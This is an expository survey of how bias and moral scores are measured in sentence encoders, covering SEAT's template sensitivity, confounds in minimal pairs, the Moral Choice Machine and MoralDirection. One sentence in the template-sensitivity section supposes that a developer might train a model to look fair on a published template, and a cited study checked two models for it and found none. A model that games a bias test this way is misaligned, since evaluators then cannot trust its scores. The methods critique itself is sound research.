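Researchers still use SEAT on newer encoders. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) applied it to a model for matching people with jobs and skills, and found significant associations between gender and occupation in both that model and the encoder it is built on. The paper likewise treats a non-significant result as a failure to detect bias.

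### How bleached is a bleached template?

If bleached templates add no meaning, it should not matter which one researchers use. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested this by drawing 20 random subsets of ten occupations from each of two lists, one of stereotypically female jobs and one of stereotypically male jobs. They computed SEAT scores for these subsets with one template at a time. Roughly the same subsets should score as more biased with every template.

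When scores were computed from the vector for BERT's start marker, those from different bleached templates correlated very weakly, and some correlated negatively. Even "There is the ..." and "The ... is there.", which contain the same words, had a slightly negative correlation.

The study also examined the probabilities a model assigns to words in the blank. It compared templates using relative entropy, which is zero when two templates produce identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. The table gives the distance of several templates from "This is the ...", first for the model's whole vocabulary and then for gendered words alone.

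| Template | All words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| That is the ... | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| The ... is there. | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| The ... is a person. | 2.35 | 0.17 |
| The ... is an engineer. | 4.70 | 1.49 |

Bleaching works to a degree, since the engineer template is much further from the reference than the others. But "The ... is a person." is close to the reference for gendered words, and its bias scores still correlate negatively with those of some other templates. A template can therefore seem gender-neutral in its blank and still change the ranking of occupations.

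One remedy is to keep the sentences but use only the vector of the inserted word, taken before pooling. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) proposed this because the rest of the sentence can obscure a bias. Delobelle and colleagues found that it made scores from different templates more consistent, although some context still gets into the word's vector. However, a search engine or job-matching system usually compares pooled vectors, so the more consistent score may describe vectors that the system never uses.

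### What can go wrong in a pair

Templates make it easy to produce minimal pairs, but filling a slot doesn't guarantee that only the tested word changes. The best-known list of such problems comes from a 2021 audit by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues of four bias benchmarks, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. These two score word probabilities, not embeddings. CrowS-Pairs, for example, pairs a sentence that expresses a stereotype with a version about a different group, and compares the probabilities a language model assigns to the words they share. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) summarises the audit's findings as unstated assumptions, ambiguities and inconsistencies, including a lack of clarity about what the benchmarks measure. The same faults would damage an embedding test, because a sentence vector also depends on every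 word in the sentence.

A template that works for *lawyer* becomes ungrammatical with *engineer* unless "a" changes to "an". In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) added typical learners' errors to test sentences and measured how much more accurately language models resolved a pronoun when the answer fitted a gender stereotype. When errors affected about 30% of the words, this gap grew from 29.2 to 34.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.7 to 12.2 for Qwen2.5 32B. They put the same errors into both sentences of a pair, because an error in only one would have mixed the effect of gender with the effect of bad grammar. These results concern models' answers, but the same precaution applies to embeddings.

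Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, used the model to choose the most natural determiner for each gendered noun. Sometimes this gave *my father* but *your mother*, which would have confounded gender with the determiner, so they added *your father* and *my mother* to pair each gender with both determiners.

Under mean pooling, a word has less influence in a longer sentence, so both sentences in a pair should have the same number of tokens. Matching the number of words is not enough, because models split rare names into several tokens. Suppose "This is Katie." has four tokens, counting the full stop. *Katie* then supplies a quarter of the average. If another name splits into three tokens, the sentence has six tokens and the name supplies half. The second name would move the sentence vector more even if the model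 associated both names with the same things.

In SEAT, *caress* fills fourteen sentences, but *freedom* fills fewer because it has no natural plural. The formula averages over all the sentences, so *caress* counts for more than *freedom* in the definition of pleasantness, though nobody chose that weighting. Averaging each word's sentences first would restore equal weights.

"She is a considerate person" and "She is a concerned person" come from the same template, but people would rarely write the second. Shrestha and colleagues measured plausibility with pseudo-perplexity, which hides each word in turn and measures how poorly the model predicts it. In BERT-large, the first sentence scored 1.8 and the second 13.8. When they grouped sentences about conscientiousness by score, a larger model, RoBERTa-large, showed significant gender bias in the most expected sentences but rarely in those that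 scored above 20.

They gave expected sentences more weight for this reason. This is sensible if the aim is to describe the text a model usually processes. But the weights come from the model being tested, so two models can have different scores partly because they weight the same sentences differently.

### Same meaning, different score

Even with faultless pairs, researchers have to choose a template. Seshadri and colleagues took templates from earlier bias studies and reworded them by changing the tense, switching between active and passive, substituting synonyms, or adding punctuation or a harmless phrase. Language-processing experts voted on which rewordings to keep. The study tested the model RoBERTa on four tasks, using only templates that carry content. None of the tests used cosine similarity.

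For sentiment analysis, which classifies a text as positive or negative, they tested whether the model rated otherwise identical sentences differently for men and women. Thirteen of 40 rewordings of the template gave a different result from the original. Nine turned a significant difference in favour of men into an insignificant one, three did the opposite, and one reversed the direction. The nine are weaker evidence than the reversal, because a slight change can move a result across the threshold of significance.

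The second task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A sentence about an accountant implies nothing about a man or a woman, so the right answer is always "neutral". The difference in the share of neutral answers between female and male words was −0.114 in the original template and +0.175 in the passive voice.

The largest change came from a fill-in-the-blank test of which traits the model links more strongly with men than with women. With "[person] is [trait]", 21% of negative traits leaned male. Across the rewordings, the average was 55%, which the paper reports as a 162% increase in the bias measure. However, 50% would mean no overall lean, so the average is closer to neutral than the original result. The share was 71% with "was" and under 3% with "can be described as", and this spread is more informative than the average.

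On toxicity detection, rewording the templates raised one of two bias measures by 127% and lowered the other by 25%. Some of this change may be legitimate, because the rewordings are not perfect paraphrases. "He was honest" suggests that he no longer is, and "prone to being" suits faults better than virtues. This explanation is weaker when the rewording only changes a sentence from active to passive. In either case, a researcher who has used only one template cannot tell how much the result depends on its wording.

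Shrestha and colleagues found a similar effect from adding one word. In BERT-large, sentences like "my father is cautious" linked traits of empathy more strongly with men, with a score of 2.49. When the template included the word *personality*, as in "my father possesses a cautious personality", the score fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The same happened for all nine groups of traits.

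### Template sensitivity since 2025

Bias scores still depend on wording in newer models, but recent studies better separate the effect of wording from chance. *BiAxisBias* (2026) tested eight language models with five equivalent wordings, and the bias score of a single model varied by 5 to 14 percentage points. Using three different wordings changed the outcome for 10.5% of the test items on average, while running the same wording three times changed 6.3%. More than half of the apparent sensitivity could therefore be chance. An embedding model normally gives a sentence the same vector every time, so variation between runs would not explain SEAT's sensitivity to wording.

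The ranking of the models in *BiAxisBias* was mostly stable across wordings. GPT-OSS 20B was always the least biased, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied between third and sixth. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) likewise found that wording changed the size of the bias but never its direction. GPT-4.1-mini's score in English ranged from 0.264 to 0.475. In Bangla, Qwen3-8B went from the least to the most biased of three models, although the runs also used different software. *BanglaBBQ* recommends comparing scores only under the same prompt.

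Changing the template can also reverse the direction of the measured bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined five reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. An alternative template changed 13% to 23% of the individual choices between a stereotype and its opposite, and it reversed the sign of the overall score for two of the models.

A developer could also train a model to look fair on a published template. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) checked for this in two closed models that rated places on qualities such as the intelligence of their inhabitants. Neither model showed less bias under the original wording than under the new wording. Rewording mainly changed how often GPT-6 Luna refused to answer. In one condition, reversing the scale raised its refusal rate from 10% to 61%. Embedding models can't refuse, so their scores don't have this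 problem.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, come closest to an embedding test. They trained a simple classifier to tell groups apart using the internal vectors of six open-weight language models. It separated the groups almost perfectly on pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but did much worse when only a fraction of the texts carried any sign of a group. Such pairs therefore overstate how easily the groups can be told apart in realistic text. Separation alone is also not evidence of a stereotype, because the classifier can succeed whenever a model's vectors differ between *he* and *she*. Evidence of a stereotype would be, for instance, that "She is a doctor" lies further from sentences about competence than "He is a doctor" does.

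### Treating templates as a sample

Researchers can manage most of these problems by treating their templates as a small sample of the many they could have written. The simplest check is to remove one template at a time and recompute the result. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) does this, and also repeatedly redraws the set of templates at random to see how much the result varies.

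Shrestha and colleagues build the variation into a statistical model, which in simplified form is

score = baseline + b × gender + template offset + word offset + error

Here b is the bias, and the two offsets adjust for templates and words that tend to produce higher scores for everyone. In a reanalysis of an earlier study of 104 nouns, b was 0.40, close to the original 0.35, but gender explained only 6% of the variation in the scores.

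The offsets solve only part of the problem, because each one shifts the scores for men and women equally, but the gap between men and women differed between templates with and without the word *personality*. A model that let b vary by template would capture this, but with only six templates its margin of error would probably be much wider.

### Repairing a faulty pair

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an encoder places women engineers further from competence than it places men, and starts with the invented pair in the first row below.

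| Repair | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | John is an engineer who leads his team. | Latisha is a engineer and has lead her team through a difficult year. |
| Grammar | John is an engineer who leads his team. | Latisha is an engineer and has led her team through a difficult year. |
| Content and length | John is an engineer who leads his team. | Latisha is an engineer who leads her team. |
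| Pronoun | John is an engineer who leads a team. | Latisha is an engineer who leads a team. |
| Name | John is an engineer who leads a team. | Lisa is an engineer who leads a team. |

Correcting *a engineer* and *has lead* removes errors that only the second sentence had. The researcher then has to remove the "difficult year", because it makes the sentence longer and adds an unpleasant idea that could by itself move the vector away from competence. The sentences now differ only in the name and in *his* or *her*. Both signal gender, so the researcher could not tell which one changed the score. Replacing the pronoun with *a* leaves the name as the only difference.

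*John* and *Latisha* differ in the race they suggest as well as in gender. Replacing *Latisha* with *Lisa* removes the difference in race. A study of race would instead keep *Latisha* and pair it with another woman's name, such as *Emily*. The researcher should then check that the encoder splits both names into the same number of tokens and that the names are about equally common in text.

The last step is to repeat the comparison with other names and templates, and with *nurse* in place of *engineer*. If the gap between John and Lisa is just as large for nurses, the encoder links the names themselves with competence, and the word *engineer* does not widen the gap.

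## Moral scores from questions and answers

Templates can hold actions as well as names. *The Moral Choice Machine* (Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues, 2019) scored how acceptable actions are by putting them into questions such as "Should I [action]?" and checking whether each question's vector lay closer to a "yes" or a "no" answer. A longer paper with the same title (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020) extended the method from single verbs to phrases, and from one encoder to versions retrained on old books and news.

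The encoder was not explicitly taught which actions are wrong, but both papers argue that ordinary text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints" of people's moral choices. They limit the claim to deontological ethics, which concerns whether an act is right or wrong in itself, rather than its consequences or the character of the person who would do it.

### From an action to a number

The method uses ten questions, each with a pair of opposite answers.

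| Questions | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is it okay to …? Is it allowed to …? Is it recommended to …? Is it desired to …? Is it polite to …? Is it good behaviour to …? Is it exemplary to …? | Yes, it is. / No, it is not. |
| Should I …? | Yes, you should. / No, you should not. |
| Shall I …? | Yes, you shall. / No, you shall not. |
| May I …? | Yes, you may. / No, you may not. |

Take the action *harm people*. Inserting it gives "Should I harm people?", "Is it okay to harm people?" and eight more questions. The Universal Sentence Encoder turns every question and answer into a vector of 512 numbers. For a question q, a "yes" answer a and a "no" answer b, the score is

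bias(q, a, b) = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Should I harm people?" has a cosine of 0.50 with the "yes" answer and 0.57 with the "no" answer. Its score is the difference, −0.07. If "Is it polite to harm people?" has cosines of 0.42 and 0.45, its score is −0.03. The action's moral score is the average over all ten questions, which came to −0.058 for *harm people*.

This score is the word-level association from WEAT, with one sentence in each attribute set. Seven of the ten questions share the same two answers, so most of the score depends on how the encoder embeds "Yes, it is." and "No, it is not." The wording of the other answers varies within the papers. Their tables list "Yes, you should.", but their abstracts and diagrams have "Yes, I should."

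Averaging is meant to stop any one question from deciding the result because, as Schramowski and colleagues point out, "Is it okay to" and "Is it recommended to" can call for different answers. But the ten questions also cover different things. For example, murder is forbidden, but it would be odd to call it impolite, and having brunch is allowed but not exemplary. The average mixes law, manners, practical advice and morality in fixed proportions that nobody has justified.

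The method also assumes that a fitting answer has a higher cosine with the question than an unfitting one. *Universal Sentence Encoder* gives some reason to expect this, because it describes training the model to match remarks in conversations with their replies. Schramowski and colleagues give a few examples with fuller answers. For "What to put in the toaster?", *bread* scored 0.62, *old pizza* 0.49, *a sock* 0.42 and *my hamster* 0.39. For "What is good behavior?", *love your parents* scored 0.29 and *rob a bank* 0.10.

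The toaster example is weaker support than it looks, because bread and toasters appear together in text whether or not anyone asks a question. The answer "Yes, it is." has no words related to the question's topic, and distinguishing it from "No, it is not." depends on the encoder handling negation well. Other researchers had found that language models tend to be equally likely to produce a fact and its negation, and Schramowski and colleagues confirmed the problem in their own investigation.

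A check of the method on gender used questions like "Was the plumber here today?" with the answers "Yes, he was." and "Yes, she was." *Receptionist* and *nurse* came out as female, and *plumber* and *president* as male. This shows that paired answers can detect a known association, but not that "yes" and "no" detect approval, since the gender test measures associations with the words *he* and *she* themselves.

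### Pleasant verbs as "Dos"

To test the moral scores, the researchers needed actions that people broadly approve or disapprove of. They chose these using word embeddings instead of a survey. They took about 20,000 verbs from word2vec vectors trained on Google News and computed each verb's association with 46 positive words and 55 negative words. The 50 verbs with the highest values became the "Dos" and the 50 with the lowest became the "Don'ts".

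The word lists came from Implicit Association Tests, which use them to define pleasantness. The positive list includes *rainbow*, *diamond* and *vacation*, and the negative list includes *cancer*, *poverty* and *vomit*. None of these is a moral term. The resulting verbs are pleasant or unpleasant in much the same way. The Dos include *brunch*, *picnic*, *sightsee* and *nuzzle*. The Don'ts include *murder* and *torture*, but also *rot*, *suppurate*, *miscount* and *exculpate*, which means to clear someone of blame. Keeping a promise and telling the truth do not appear among the Dos or the Don'ts.

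Some of the selected verbs also appear on the word lists used to select them. Eleven of the Dos, such as *hug*, *love* and *cheer*, are among the 46 positive words, and six of the Don'ts, such as *murder* and *poison*, are among the 55 negative words. A word has a cosine of 1 with itself, so under the printed formula this match alone contributes 1/46, or 0.022, to *hug*'s total association of 0.115.

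As a check, Jentzsch and colleagues looked the verbs up in AFINN, a dictionary that rates words from −5 to 5. The 24 Dos with a rating averaged 2.34 and the 19 Don'ts −2.37. They took this as confirmation of the two groups and concluded that the verbs are "commonly agreed" Dos and Don'ts. But AFINN rates valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a word is, and the verbs were selected by valence, so the check confirms only that the selection method worked.

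### What the correlation of 0.73 shows

In the 2019 results, the Dos had a mean moral score of −0.007 and the Don'ts −0.369. The standard deviation was 0.18 for the Dos, 0.17 for the Don'ts and 0.25 for all hundred verbs. The difference between the two means is very unlikely to be due to chance (t-test, t = 10.20). Across the hundred verbs, the moral scores correlated at 0.73 with the word-level associations used to select the verbs.

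These figures are sums over the ten questions, so they are ten times as large as the averages used elsewhere. *Smile*, for example, scores 0.348 as a sum and 0.034 as an average. The 2020 paper repeats the old means, which are based on sums, beside tables of averages. This makes *harm people*, at −0.058, look mild against an average Don't of −0.369. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019) confirms that the average Don't is −0.037 on the same scale, so *harm people* scores well below the average Don't.

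The papers put the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable at about −0.2 for sums, or −0.02 for averages. Zero cannot be the boundary because the average Do scores almost exactly zero. Questions in general are slightly closer to "no" than to "yes".

That the groups differ at all is a real finding. The associations came from word2vec and the moral scores from a separate sentence encoder with different training text, so the agreement is not a quirk of one set of vectors. The correlation of 0.73 adds very little to it, however. The following calculation does not appear in the papers but uses their figures. Suppose we know nothing about a verb except whether it is a Do or a Don't, and code this as 1 or 0. For two groups of equal size, the correlation between that label and the moral score is half the difference between the group means, divided by the overall standard deviation:

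r = ((−0.007 + 0.369) / 2) / 0.25 = 0.181 / 0.25 = 0.72

The t-value leads to the same result, since 10.20/√(10.20² + 98) is also 0.72. Group membership alone therefore gives nearly the whole correlation.

This happens because the researchers kept only the two ends of the scale and left out more than 99% of the verbs. The papers print both scores for ten Dos and ten Don'ts. The word-level associations of these verbs run from 0.090 to 0.130 for the Dos and from −0.131 to −0.099 for the Don'ts, and they correlate at 0.995 with the label "Do" or "Don't" alone. If the correlation with the label were that high for all hundred verbs, the overall correlation between the two scores could range only from about 0.65, if they disagreed perfectly about the verbs within each group, to about 0.79, if they agreed perfectly.

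Within the printed groups, the two scores correlate at −0.13 for the Dos and −0.44 for the Don'ts. Twenty verbs are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since they were chosen for their extreme moral scores. But the order is hard to defend on moral grounds. *Murder* has the least negative score of the ten Don'ts, at −0.051, while *rot* has −0.055 and *negative*, which is rarely used as a verb, has −0.076.

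*BERT has a Moral Compass* repeated the test on the same verbs with Sentence-BERT, and the correlation rose to 0.88. The paper infers that better language models have a more accurate moral compass. However, the group means and standard deviations it reports imply that the split between pleasant and unpleasant verbs alone would produce a correlation of about 0.87, so the gain mostly shows that Sentence-BERT separates the two groups more cleanly.

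### "Kill time" and "kill people"

Schramowski and colleagues' best argument is that their scores reflect context without anyone writing rules for individual cases. A word-level test gives *kill* one score, although killing time is harmless and killing people is not. They report a score of 0.009 for *kill time* and −0.047 for *kill people*, with *kill a killer* and *kill mosquitos* in between. *Have a gun to hunt animals* also ranks above *have a gun to kill people*, and *help coworkers* above *help a thief*.

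Any useful moral score would have to take context into account. In the later study *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) asked 29 people 117 yes-or-no questions about actions on their own and the same actions in context. Adding context changed the answers significantly.

The encoder may not arrive at *kill time* by combining the meanings of its words. The version used for these scores starts by averaging vectors for single words and for pairs of neighbouring words, so it can store *kill time* as a unit. The word *time* may also raise scores by itself, since *steal time* (0.003) and *waste time* (0.002) are also among the 25 highest-scoring phrases. The same ten questions can give opposite results with a different encoder. With Sentence-BERT, *waste time* ranks as the worst phrase and *harm people* as the ninth worst.

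The ranking breaks down when the actions have little in common. *Eat animal products* scored −0.061, below *kill people*. *Torture prisoners* appeared among the 25 highest-scoring phrases at 0.003. Some other results from the same list:

| Action | Moral score |
|---|---|
| Smile to a murderer | 0.006 |
| Torture prisoners | 0.003 |
| Have a gun to kill people | −0.039 |
| Go to church | −0.040 |
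| Eat bread | −0.041 |
| Be vegetarian | −0.046 |
| Kill people | −0.047 |
| Pursue the truth | −0.049 |
| Eat meat | −0.049 |
| Trust humans | −0.053 |
| Harm people | −0.058 |
| Eat animal products | −0.061 |

The authors admit that rankings of very different actions are questionable. They could not trace the odd scores to their sources because the encoder's training data was not public. "Should I eat meat?" and "Is it recommended to eat bread?" may have scored oddly because they resemble questions about diet, to which the usual answer might well be no. The scores would then reflect dietary advice rather than moral judgment.

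The 2021 study shows a clear mismatch between the Moral Choice Machine's scores and human opinion. It scored people's yes or no answers on a scale from −1 (everyone says no) to 1 (everyone says yes). For eating meat, the average was 0.0 among the 29 participants in Darmstadt and 0.8 among 234 people recruited online. For killing people, the averages were −1.0 and −0.8. The Moral Choice Machine gives the two actions almost the same score, with eating meat slightly lower.

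Comparisons can fail even when the object is the same. For example, *harm people* scores below *kill people*. The method works best when the verb stays the same and only its context changes, which is the use the authors defend.

### Harming lovely people

Schramowski and colleagues found that they could fool their own method by adding kind adjectives to a cruel action.

| Action | Moral score |
|---|---|
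| Harm people | −0.058 |
| Harm good people | −0.035 |
| Harm good and nice people | −0.0261 |
| Harm good, nice and friendly people | −0.0213 |
| Harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people | 0.0191 |

The last score is slightly higher than the one for *gift*. Most people would think harming good people is at least as bad as harming people in general, so a measure of morality should have stayed the same or fallen. A measure of valence should rise, because the phrase contains more pleasant words.

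Averaging explains how this can happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *harm* contributes −0.6 to the score of "Is it okay to harm people?" and the other five words contribute nothing. The average over six words is −0.1. Adding seven adjectives worth 0.1 each, plus the word *and*, raises the average to 0.1/14, or about 0.007, over fourteen words. The real encoder passes the average through further layers, so its arithmetic is more complicated, but pleasant words can outweigh *harm* in the same way.

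The increase in score does not seem to come only from extra words diluting the verb, whatever the adjectives mean. Dilution should move the score towards the middle of the scale, about −0.02, and leave it there. The phrase with three adjectives had already reached that point, and adding four more raised the score well above it. Long questions may still score higher in general. Neutral adjectives, as in *harm tall, quiet and elderly people*, would test this, and unpleasant ones should lower the score if valence is responsible.

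A score that tracks valence will often give the right moral answer, because people mostly describe wrong acts in unpleasant words. Valence and morality differ when something pleasant is wrong or something unpleasant is right. The selection of the hundred verbs left out nearly all such cases, and the phrases contain only a few. *Pursue the truth* is admirable but scores worse than killing people. Cuddling a prisoner (0.011) and smiling to a murderer both score among the Dos, as one would expect if the pleasant verb affects the score more than the person it is directed at.

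The scores may still contain something beyond valence. For instance, *kill time* scores higher than *kill*, although *time* is not an especially pleasant word. One could test statistically whether the scores still predict moral judgements when valence is held constant, but this would require human ratings of both valence and morality for the same actions.

TU Darmstadt's project web page, *The Moral Choice Machine*, acknowledges that people cannot debate a dilemma with the system or ask it whether virtue ethics is better than Kant's ethics. The 2021 study warns against using language models for moral advice.

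### Retraining on old books and news

If a score reflects the text an encoder was trained on, training on different texts should give different scores. Schramowski and colleagues took the already trained Universal Sentence Encoder and trained it further on one collection of text at a time. They trained it to predict the sentences before and after a given sentence, and combined this with a supervised task. After a million training steps, they asked the ten questions again.

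The collection of news from 1987 contained about 107,000 sentences, while the collection of nineteenth-century books contained 231 million. The religious and constitutional collection contained 168,000 sentences from the Bible, the Quran, the Book of Mormon, a Buddhist text and the constitutions of 193 countries.

The table shows where some actions ranked in each collection, from 1 (most acceptable) to 125. A dagger (†) means that the action and its context never occur together within two consecutive sentences of the collection. A double dagger (‡) means that the verb itself never occurs in the collection.

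| Action | News 1987 | News 1996–97 | News 2008–09 | Religious and constitutional | Books 1510–1699 | Books 1700–1799 | Books 1800–1899 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become a good parent | 3 | 1 | 9 | 31 | 26 | 75 | 3 |
| Go to church | 94† | 19 | 27 | 11 | 110 | 73 | 57 |
| Kill time | 51 | 76 | 1 | 16 | 63 | 79 | 24 |
| Travel to Germany | 66 | 48 | 45 | 2† | 21 | 18 | 32 |
| Trust a machine | 73† | 86 | 56 | 118† | 97† | 121 | 13 |
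| Divorce my wife | 123‡ | 115 | 125 | 96 | 47 | 28 | 123 |
| Be moral | 27 | 68 | 53 | 121 | 19 | 32 | 113 |
| Kill people | 107 | 123 | 84 | 67 | 75 | 98 | 122 |

Some of the changes look right. *Go to church* reaches rank 11 in the religious and constitutional texts. In the news, becoming a good parent drops from first place to ninth by 2008–09, while going to work and going to school rise into the top three. The paper interprets this as a shift in values from family towards work and education, but Reuters, the source of all three news collections, may also have changed what it wrote about.

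Other results don't fit the claim that the method tracks moral change. The paper states that killing people is extremely negative in every collection, but in the religious and constitutional texts this action ranks 67th of 125, near the middle. Being moral ranks 121st there. In books from 1510 to 1699, *torture myself* and *torture my friend* are among the five most acceptable actions. The zero point also differs between collections. All 125 actions score above zero in the religious and constitutional texts, even *be an evil person*, so researchers can compare ranks between collections but not the signs of the scores.

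Many of the scored actions never occur in the collection whose values the scores are supposed to reveal. The 1987 news does not contain four of its five highest-ranked actions, including *smile to my friend* and *help coworkers*, or three of its five lowest-ranked. *Travel to Germany* is the second most acceptable action in the religious and constitutional texts, though none of them mentions it.

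A phrase's score may still be informative when the phrase is absent from the text, because embeddings generalise. If a text often praises friends and smiles, for example, the score for smiling to friends may reflect that. A missing verb is a bigger problem, as with *divorce* in the 1987 news. The encoder began with vectors learned from recent web text, including Wikipedia and discussion forums, so anything it contains about divorce after retraining must come from that text or from changes that other words caused. Schramowski and colleagues observe that scores change whether or not an action occurs in the text, and leave the reasons to future work.

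Their observation weakens the historical reading, because it means a change in score is not evidence that the writers of the period felt differently about the action. *Divorce my wife* ranks 123rd in the 1987 news, even though no one there writes about divorcing, and 115th and 125th in the later news, where people do. Retraining several times on the same collection would show how far ranks move by chance. Retraining on text with every mention of divorce removed would show how much of the score depends on what the writers said about it.

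## Moral and fairness directions in the embedding space

The Moral Choice Machine compares each question with a "yes" and a "no", so its scores depend on where the encoder places those two answers. In 2021, Schramowski and colleagues introduced MoralDirection, a method that doesn't use the answers. They looked for a moral direction, a line through the embedding space along which acceptable and unacceptable actions separate. A phrase's score is its position on that line.

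MoralDirection is based on the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Gender has natural pairs such as *she* and *he*, but a verb like *steal* has no exact opposite, so MoralDirection starts from a mixed list of verbs.

### From a list of verbs to a score

The method has six steps:

1. Choose 64 verbs. The published list has 24 pleasant ones (*smile*, *thank*), 24 unpleasant ones (*murder*, *slander*) and 16 others (*eat*, *travel*, *lie*).
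2. Insert each verb into the ten questions of the Moral Choice Machine, such as "Should I lie?", and turn every question into a vector with Sentence-BERT.
3. Average the ten vectors, which leaves one vector per verb.
4. Run a principal component analysis on the 64 vectors and keep the first component, a vector m of length 1.
5. Embed any new phrase as a vector u and compute score(u) = u · m.
6. Divide by the largest absolute score, which belongs to *kill people*, so that the scores run from −1 to 1.

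Principal component analysis, which Bolukbasi and colleagues also used, subtracts the overall average ū from each vector and then finds the m that maximises

sum of ((uᵢ − ū) · m)² over all verbs

The explained variance is the share of the total spread that lies along m. The second component is the direction of greatest spread at a right angle to the first. The analysis uses no labels and does not distinguish the two ends of the line, so the researchers have to decide which end counts as good.

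In an invented example, an encoder has only two dimensions, approval and physical effort. *Help* has the vector (3, 1), *thank* (3, −1), *murder* (−3, 1) and *slander* (−3, −1). The average squared distance from the centre is 9 along approval and 1 along effort, so the first component is approval, and it explains 90% of the variance. If the same encoder is given *carry* (1, 3), *nod* (1, −3), *dig* (−1, 3) and *yawn* (−1, −3) instead, the first component becomes effort, which also explains 90% of the variance, and *help* and *murder* would both score 1 on it.

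For BERT, the first component explained about a quarter of the variance (25.64%), although the researchers call this the majority. For the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first component explained 12.11% and the second 7.86%, and the researchers concluded that this encoder has no single clear moral direction.

### How well the scores match people's answers

Schramowski and colleagues compared the scores with the answers to their 117 yes-or-no questions. The correlation was 0.78 for the 29 students in Darmstadt, which means the scores account for about 61% of the variation in the students' answers. It was 0.79 for the 234 online participants, who came from ten countries, with the largest groups in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. BERT's second and third components had almost no correlation with the answers (0.03 and −0.01).

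The table shows some of the hits and misses. All the scores run from −1 to 1.

| Phrase | MoralDirection | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Having fun | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
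| Stealing | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

The method gives *killing time* and *killing people* very different scores, as the Moral Choice Machine did, but it gives eating meat the same score as stealing. It also gives a wide range of scores to actions that people approve of about equally. Greeting a friend, having fun, having savings and helping old people all have human scores between 0.8 and 1.0, while their MoralDirection scores range from 0.1 to 0.8. Much of the correlation therefore probably comes from separating approved actions from disapproved ones, and less from ranking the actions within each group.

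The error for self-defence with a gun is of a different kind, because no single score could have matched both groups of people. The score matches the students' answers exactly but is far from those of the online participants.

The test phrases also contain few new verbs. Of the 24 verbs in the published list of questions, 23 are among the 64 that define the direction (*acknowledge* is the exception). The correlation is therefore good evidence that the direction extends from a bare verb to the same verb in context, but it is little evidence about verbs that the researchers left out.

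Schramowski and colleagues also used the direction to filter the output of GPT-2, an early language model. The filter removed any possible next word that would push the text's score below a threshold. The share of test prompts that led to at least one highly toxic continuation fell from 9.82% to 1.17%. A list of banned words did worse, so the direction picks up more than single offensive terms. But insults and threats are unpleasant as well as wrong, so a direction that tracked only valence might have filtered them just as well.

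### What the choice of verbs puts in

To justify their list, the researchers drew three random sets of 64 verbs from the 1,000 most common English verbs and computed a direction from each set. Scores on these directions correlated with the human answers at 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. The first component explained only 14% to 15% of the variance in each set.

The third set includes *strive*, *interview*, *fade* and *telephone*, along with a few harmful verbs such as *kill*. Its correlation is −0.01 because these verbs, like *carry* and *yawn* in the invented example, differ more in some other respect than in approval. BERT's vectors still contain information about approval, since the same vectors gave the correlation of 0.78.

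The direction therefore comes partly from BERT's embeddings and partly from the researchers' choice of verbs. Nobody chose the first two random sets for moral contrast, and they still gave moderate correlations. This suggests that approval, or something close to it, is among the larger differences between English verbs in BERT's space. The researchers took most of their own verbs from the two ends of a scale, which increased the variation along that scale and ensured that it came out as the direction of greatest variation.

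A second list of Dos and Don'ts, which shared no verbs with the original, produced a similar direction (correlation 0.92), so the result does not depend on individual verbs. But both lists derive from the Moral Choice Machine, which selected verbs for their closeness to pleasant or unpleasant words like *rainbow* and *vomit*. Their agreement therefore cannot show whether the direction reflects morality or valence. The roughly neutral score for *apologize* hints at valence, since an apology is often right but seldom pleasant. A better test would use many verbs whose morality and valence differ, such as *confess* and *atone*, which are often right but unpleasant, and *gloat* and *flatter*, which are often pleasant but wrong.

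### The same method in five languages

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, repeated the analysis in English, Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. They machine-translated the verbs and questions and tested single-language models as well as the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R. They first made sentence vectors by averaging the token vectors, then trained the encoders on pairs of sentences, as Reimers and Gurevych had done for Sentence-BERT. The table gives the correlations with the human answers.

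| Model | Sentence vectors | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | Plain average | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.62 |
| XLM-R | Plain average | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Single-language models | Plain average | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R | Trained on sentence pairs | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Single-language models | Trained on sentence pairs | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

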